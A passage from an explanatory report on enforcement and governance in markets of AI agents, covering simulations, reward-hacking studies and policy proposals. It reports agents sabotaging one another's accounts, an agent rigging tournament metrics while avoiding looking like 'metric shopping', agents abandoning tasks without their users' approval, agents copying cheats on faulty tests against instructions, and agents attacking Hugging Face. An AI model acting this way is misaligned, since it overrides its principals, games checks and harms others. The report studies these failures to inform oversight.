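- **Court.** A complaint costs 1. If the public ledger confirms it, the cheat pays 5 and the victim receives 3. A false complaint costs another 2.
- **Private punishment.** Any agent can spend 1 to take 3 away from another.
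- **Regulator.** Software monitors all trades, and it automatically fines or suspends agents that cheat too often.

The table shows the honest agents' average earnings, added up over the rounds.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
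| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Private punishment | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator acts before anyone has lost anything, and an honest agent gives up nothing by using it. The court and private punishment act after the loss, and someone has to pay to use them, so each agent prefers to leave the punishing to others. A victim that wins in court keeps 2 after the fee, less than the 3 it would have gained from one unit of the promised goods. Ng and Shen report that the court rarely prosecuted anyone.

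This explains why punishment achieved little, but not why it did harm. If agents had ignored the court, they should have earned about as much as with no mechanism. Instead they earned a third less in the first 50 rounds, before the cheating programs arrived. They may have wasted money punishing one another or traded less. The regulator also punishes after the offense, but victims pay nothing for it, and honest agents did slightly better with it than with no mechanism. Who pays for enforcement may therefore matter as much as whether it comes before or after the offense.

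Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once, so small differences mean little. In another run with the mediator, they replaced the simple cheating programs with language models told to sabotage the market, and the honest agents' earnings rose by 14%, about the same as the mediator's lead over the next best mechanism. The mediator's lead over private punishment is much harder to attribute to chance, since honest agents earned more than twice as much with the mediator. The most effective sabotage cut earnings under the mediator by 13%. The saboteurs cited real trades but invented bad motives for them, and the victims could not check those motives against the ledger.

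Contracts did worse than no mechanism in this market, although they had the best overall result in CoopEval. Agents had to propose and sign a new contract for each trade, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without a mechanism. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6.

The mediator could guarantee both sides of a trade because the simulation's software controlled all the goods. An escrow contract has similar control, but only over the assets on its own blockchain.

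### Institutions that agents set up themselves

Agents sometimes create their own ways of settling a conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model, initially unaware of one another, each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. They quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and retaliated by disabling one another's accounts and running scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' software. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, whereas 98% of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

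In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament to decide which programming language performed best. In the run that Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust looked for metrics that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust. It reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their claims to the program.

The tournament ended the conflict without a central authority or penalties. But one of the contestants had helped choose the rules, which gave it a chance to favor itself. Only their own agreement kept the losers from starting again. All three agents were also copies of one model, and a competitor's agent might not have stood down so readily. The losers' users might also have been unhappy with the outcome, because their agents had abandoned the assigned task under a deal the users had not approved.

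Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, lets agents write laws that software enforces. Five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish per round. They propose laws as short programs, preview each law's effects, and vote. The software applies every approved law each round.

When fish were plentiful, the group lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs without lawmaking and 75% of runs with it, a difference that is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could supply only 28 fish per round for a group that needed 35, the rates were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

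The agents could have survived by expelling a member, and they often proposed it. But they passed only 1.6% of the expulsion laws whose preview named the victim. Rehm then had models vote repeatedly on a single expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview did not mention it. A difference remained even when the models saw the full program. An agent that wants a harsh penalty adopted could therefore write it to take effect only under some future condition.

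### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Enforcement by peers works only if most agents stay honest after seeing someone cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected every correct program. The instructions told agents not to tailor their programs to the tests, and to report any task they could not complete.

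When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' earlier programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating program marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest programs.

Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. In another, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, which lowered copying only from 96% to 68%.

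Vaid suggests two explanations: agents may treat acceptance as permission, and the copied program shows them how to pass the faulty test. In support of the first, 30 of 68 agents who had seen no cheat still cheated after reading that programs are accepted if they pass the tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The second would explain why agents also copied rejected cheats, since a rejected program still shows the method.

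A public ledger that records each offense and its punishment may also teach others how to commit the offense. Reviewers could keep the details of rejected cheats out of the shared record, but other participants would then have less evidence for checking the reviewers. Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected cheats stops others from copying them.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

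In these experiments, one visible violation was enough to make most agents stop following the rules. This is a problem for mechanisms that rely on ex post Nash equilibrium, which assumes that the other agents follow the rules. However, Vaid's agents had no money at stake and faced no penalty for copying a cheating attempt that had been rejected, so the results do not show what they would have done if they could lose a deposit.

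The effect also depends on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order with other versions of Claude and GPT. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52–85% of its programs, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. GPT-5.5 cheated more often when it could try again after an honest program had failed. An owner therefore cannot assume that an agent is safe because a particular company made its model.

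Hu and colleagues also tested AI agents as reviewers. The reviewers blocked most cheating programs, but the strictest ones also rejected some correct programs. Most reviewers let more cheating programs through when they knew that a program had passed the flawed tests. Several models that assigned work based on past test results also chose a cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same agent. A reputation system built on a flawed check could reward cheating agents in the same way.

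### From simulations to deployed markets

A simulation lets researchers change one rule and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible in a deployed market. With enough runs, differences between conditions can therefore show that a rule affects behavior. In the simulated town, five runs with identical rules had between 2 and 123 crimes. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing only the rules of exchange in an artificial economy changes the answers to basic questions about it. The size of a rule's effect may not carry over to other settings. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that economic simulations with language models are often limited to two agents and a fixed way of interacting.

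Identity and ownership also work differently in real markets. Anchor kept its name throughout, while an agent in an open market could escape its record by registering under a new name. But Anchor also had no owner who lost money when it was punished. A real owner who kept paying fines could rewrite the agent's instructions or shut it down, so punishment might work better in practice than it did in the town. To test this, a simulation would have to let owners change their agents between rounds.

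There is little evidence so far of agents policing one another outside experiments. In 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face, using methods they had shared with one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. In Vaid's networks, the experimenter had planted the agents whose warnings slowed cheating.

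## Proposals for governing markets of AI agents

If agents rarely police one another, someone else has to enforce the rules of their markets. The main proposals would give this job to the institutions that issue currencies and credentials, the clients who hire agents, a panel of human judges, or a state that keeps a register. So far, almost no experimental results support any of these proposals.

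### A separate economy for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly Google DeepMind researchers, classify agent markets along two dimensions. The first is whether a market is intentional, meaning that someone designed it for a purpose, or emergent, meaning that it arose as people adopted agents. The second is whether it is permeable, so that money and crises pass easily between it and the human economy, or sealed off. They expect that without deliberate action, the agent economy will be both emergent and highly permeable, which in practice means that agents will trade in the existing economy.

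The main concern behind these proposals is speed. Many blame automated trading for the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices, and a crash among agents could likewise spread before people had time to react. One remedy is a special currency for agents, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. If prices in the agent market collapsed, whoever ran the exchange could pause conversions.

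The special currency could also make the market fairer. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount and letting their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power and data. The result should pass an "envy test", meaning that no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 100 credits, and Ann's agent spends 80 on computing time while Ben's spends 60 on a dataset. If both could buy at those prices, Ben has no reason to envy Ann, because he could have bought the computing time himself.

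The test fails if two agents badly want something and there is only one unit of it, because both bid 100 and the loser envies the winner. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that, even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other way to be heard.

An equal allowance also gives owners a reason to claim it under several names. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require proof of personhood, which shows that each account belongs to a different person. The proof could come from an iris scan or from people already verified, who vouch for the newcomer. Iris scans require trust in whoever runs the scanners, and vouching is open to Douceur's objection that fake members can vouch for more fake members.

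For other dealings, agents would carry signed credentials. A marketplace might certify that Ben's agent has completed 500 sales, and Ann's agent could check the signature before hiring it. The signature proves who issued the credential but not that the issuer was honest, so Ann's agent has to know which issuers to trust, just as it has to know which raters to trust on ERC-8004.

Software would monitor trades and flag suspicious ones, automated adjudicators could freeze accounts, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Those who run the exchange, issue the credentials and operate the monitors would therefore enforce the rules, together doing much of the work of a central authority.

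A market of AI agents may not stay sealed off. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a completely sealed market "would be useless", because agents have to trade with the rest of the economy. They also point out that no single participant controls how permeable the market is. If Ann's agent can get a better price by paying in ordinary money, she has a reason to avoid the supervised exchange, and so does everyone else.

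They answer that partial insulation can still limit the damage, and that regulators should start with small trials, such as managing a university's energy grid. Partial insulation might well contain a crash in the special currency, but it would do less to prevent attacks on computers outside the market, like the one on Hugging Face.

### Limits that loosen with trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives clients a larger role. Under "graduated authority", an agent with little reputation can handle only transactions below a certain value, and someone must oversee its work. An agent with a strong reputation works with little interference. If its reputation suddenly drops, a "circuit breaker" cancels its permissions and those it has passed on to other agents.

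Agents often hire other agents, so the framework also covers chains of delegation. Suppose Ann hires an agent to write a market report, and that agent hires another to translate documents. The first agent may give the translator access only to the documents that need translating. If the translation is wrong, Ann holds the first agent liable, and that agent makes its own claim against the translator. In a long chain, an agent may reach a "liability firebreak", where it must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

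Disputes work much as they do under UMA, with both sides posting bonds, but a panel of human experts or AI agents decides the disputes that software cannot settle.

Reputation is the weak point. On ERC-8004, a few fake ratings were usually enough to give an agent a high score. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can also build a good record honestly by taking only easy jobs. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, the temptation to cheat can grow with reputation, in which case graduated authority would remove the limits on the agents most tempted to cheat. A cap on each agent also does little against an owner with many agents, since a thousand newcomers capped at $10 each can steal $10,000 in total.

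The framework offers two partial answers. Clients could look for credentials in a specific skill from issuers they know, instead of relying on a single score. Transactions such as payments would also have "safety floors", minimum checks that apply whatever the agent's reputation. Without these floors, agents could undercut their competitors by skipping expensive checks. But clients who want the lowest price have little reason to insist on the checks, so some authority above them has to require them.

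### AgentCity's three branches

No single owner can set rules for agents that belong to many others. To address this, *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a constitutional division of power in which agents make the rules, software carries them out, and humans judge violations. The rules are smart contracts on a public blockchain, so people can read them even if they cannot follow the agents' reasoning.

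A project would go through these steps:

1. An agent proposes how to divide the project into tasks, and at least five agents must sponsor the proposal.
2. The agents debate for up to three rounds and then rank the proposals. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% must take part. The proposal that wins the most head-to-head comparisons is adopted.
3. Software checks the winning proposal against the constitution. A clerk agent then turns it into a contract by filling in a template.
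4. Agents bid for the tasks. By default, quality counts for 60% of a bid's score and price for 40%.
5. Whoever does a task must commit to a record of the work before anyone evaluates it, so that it can't invent a different record later. Software freezes suspicious work.
6. A panel of at least five humans hears serious cases. It can freeze agents, take their owners' stakes and amend the constitution.

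| Branch | Who controls it | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-making | Participating agents, with four clerk agents running the process | One owner registers many agents, a group votes as a bloc, or a clerk slants the evidence |
| Execution | Software that follows the contracts | An attacker takes over computers outside the blockchain, or one compromised model does both the work and the checking |
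| Adjudication | A panel of humans | Someone bribes the panel, or its members approve everything without looking |

The agents have less power than this division suggests. They decide which tasks to do and on what terms, but humans write the constitution, the voting procedure and the rules for evaluating agents. Ruan and Zhang assume that the clerks are honest. Both researchers work for the NetX Foundation, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) ties a related design to NetX's own blockchain and token. That version refers disputes to a "Judicial DAO", an organization that makes decisions through a blockchain. If votes there depended on token holdings, as they do in UMA, the largest holders would control its rulings.

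The protection against bribery is also weaker than Ruan and Zhang suggest. Each judge posts a stake equal to the project's value divided by the number of judges. Ruan and Zhang calculate that with seven judges, an attacker would have to compensate five for their stakes, or 71% of the project's value. They call such bribery economically irrational, but an attacker who could seize the whole project would still keep 29%. The attacker might pay even less, because taking a judge's stake requires five votes and the two remaining honest judges couldn't do it alone.

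The planned experiment has 200 agents share a limited pool of resources for 200 rounds while working on ten projects of 25 tasks each. About 15% of the agents have hostile profiles. The experiment compares four versions, with ten runs each: no governance, rules that exist only in the agents' instructions, rules enforced by contracts, and the full system with financial incentives and judges. Halfway through, the experimenters add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 with high reputations, and declare one finished project a failure.

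Ruan and Zhang predict that agents will complete more than 80% of the projects under the full system and less than 40% without governance. They published the paper before finishing the experiment, and its only results come from a five-agent pilot, which showed that the setup works. Even a clear success would reveal little about the human branch, because the judges are played by a fixed program that nobody can bribe. The full version also adds judges and financial incentives together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

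More basically, the design needs a responsible human behind every agent, and an open system may not have one. The registered owner could be a front with no money, or someone nobody can find. The panel can still take a stake in those cases. But Ruan and Zhang admit that an owner willing to lose the stake can keep misbehaving until caught, and the damage may exceed it.

### Registration by law

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, relies on the state to make owners accountable for their agents. She compares agents to companies, which must register an address and someone who accepts legal papers so that a cheated customer can sue without tracking down the shareholders. Agents would need a similar public record linking each one to a responsible person or business. The record would also help claimants in private arbitration.

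Counterparties would do most of the everyday enforcement. They would have to check an agent's registration, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country or face penalties. A regulator could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law. Law-abiding businesses would then refuse to deal with the agent, and it would quickly lose its economic value. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". Unlike slashing, it works even if the agent never posted a deposit.

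*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organizations start by refusing unregistered agents as a private rule, without a legal duty to do so, much as they turn away customers whose identity they cannot verify. It argues that one organization can do this without waiting for others, and that each one that does puts pressure on its counterparties to register.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a voluntary system that came out of a workshop in August 2026. A third-party registry gives each agent an identifier that, like a license plate, does not reveal the owner, but someone the agent has harmed can ask the registry to trace the owner. An agent could ignore the identifier for a ten-cent purchase. For a larger one, it could check that the other agent has an identifier, or ask what that agent is authorized to do. The system could begin with existing technical standards and would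 need no new law or government body.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs* why voluntary checks may not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to refuse to deal with it. Agents can present false credentials, and many businesses would rather not check, because checking costs money and drives away customers. Hadfield also notes that a private registry can manage relationships only among its members and the parties to a transaction.

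A legal duty would fill these gaps, but only where a state enforces it. An agent can run in a country without a register and sell its services elsewhere. Hadfield proposes making registration a condition of market access for foreign AI developers, and the same rule would work for agents. Customers at home would have to refuse an unregistered foreign agent, even if their government could not enforce the law against its owner.

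That leaves unregistered agents free to trade with one another. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents shut out of ordinary payment systems could turn to cryptocurrency. They suggest that AI companies train models to avoid it unless a human explicitly tells them to use it, but this would not stop an owner who can retrain the model. They also suggest stricter checks on agents that rent AI chips. This seems more promising, because an agent paid in cryptocurrency still needs a computer to run on, but it would fail if enough computer owners didn't check.

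A register must also define what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues point out that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge. If an agent makes a thousand copies of itself and one commits fraud, the regulator has to decide whether to shut down all of them. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to record each agent's ancestry and to work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

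Owners might register more willingly if they got something in return. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes limited liability, which would protect the owner's other assets unless a court found grounds to reach them. Argentina's congress is considering a bill to give AI agents a form of legal personhood, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. Hadfield and colleagues warn that owners could use such laws to shift liability onto an agent. If that agent had no money or insurance, its victims could sue it but recover nothing.

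### ARIA's Scaling Trust program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding research into how much of the enforcement agents can do themselves. Its Scaling Trust program has a budget of nearly £50 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. It pays for open-source tools, theoretical research and the Arena, a series of competitions in which AI systems must coordinate securely despite adversaries. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) says that anyone in the world will be able to compete for a share of a prize pool of several million pounds. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* gave the third quarter of 2026 as the planned launch date.

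A short project that ARIA funded to help shape the program produced an early result. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro reports that pairs of language-model agents negotiated useful contracts and then used a blockchain to enforce them as smart contracts. In CoopEval, by contrast, the experimenters' software enforced the models' contracts.

The interview gives no success rates or costs. Marro's claim that such enforcement systems "cannot be undermined" is too strong. A blockchain can execute a contract exactly as written, but the agents may have written it badly, or it may depend on an oracle that someone can bribe. Marro's team next wants to move from two agents to as many as a thousand, and from single contracts to whole organizations.

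The Arena could provide better evidence than any of these proposals has so far, but a system that survives it could still be unsafe. Contestants will look for the attacks that win prizes, while a thief in a real market may gain far more from a different attack. ARIA also funds theoretical research, partly to find guarantees that do not depend on which attacks people try.

Still, outside attackers are a harder test than attackers scripted by the designers. AgentCity's planned experiment includes a hostile voting bloc of five agents that submit identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge is the easiest kind to detect. A contestant competing for a prize would have good reason to vary the rankings to avoid detection.
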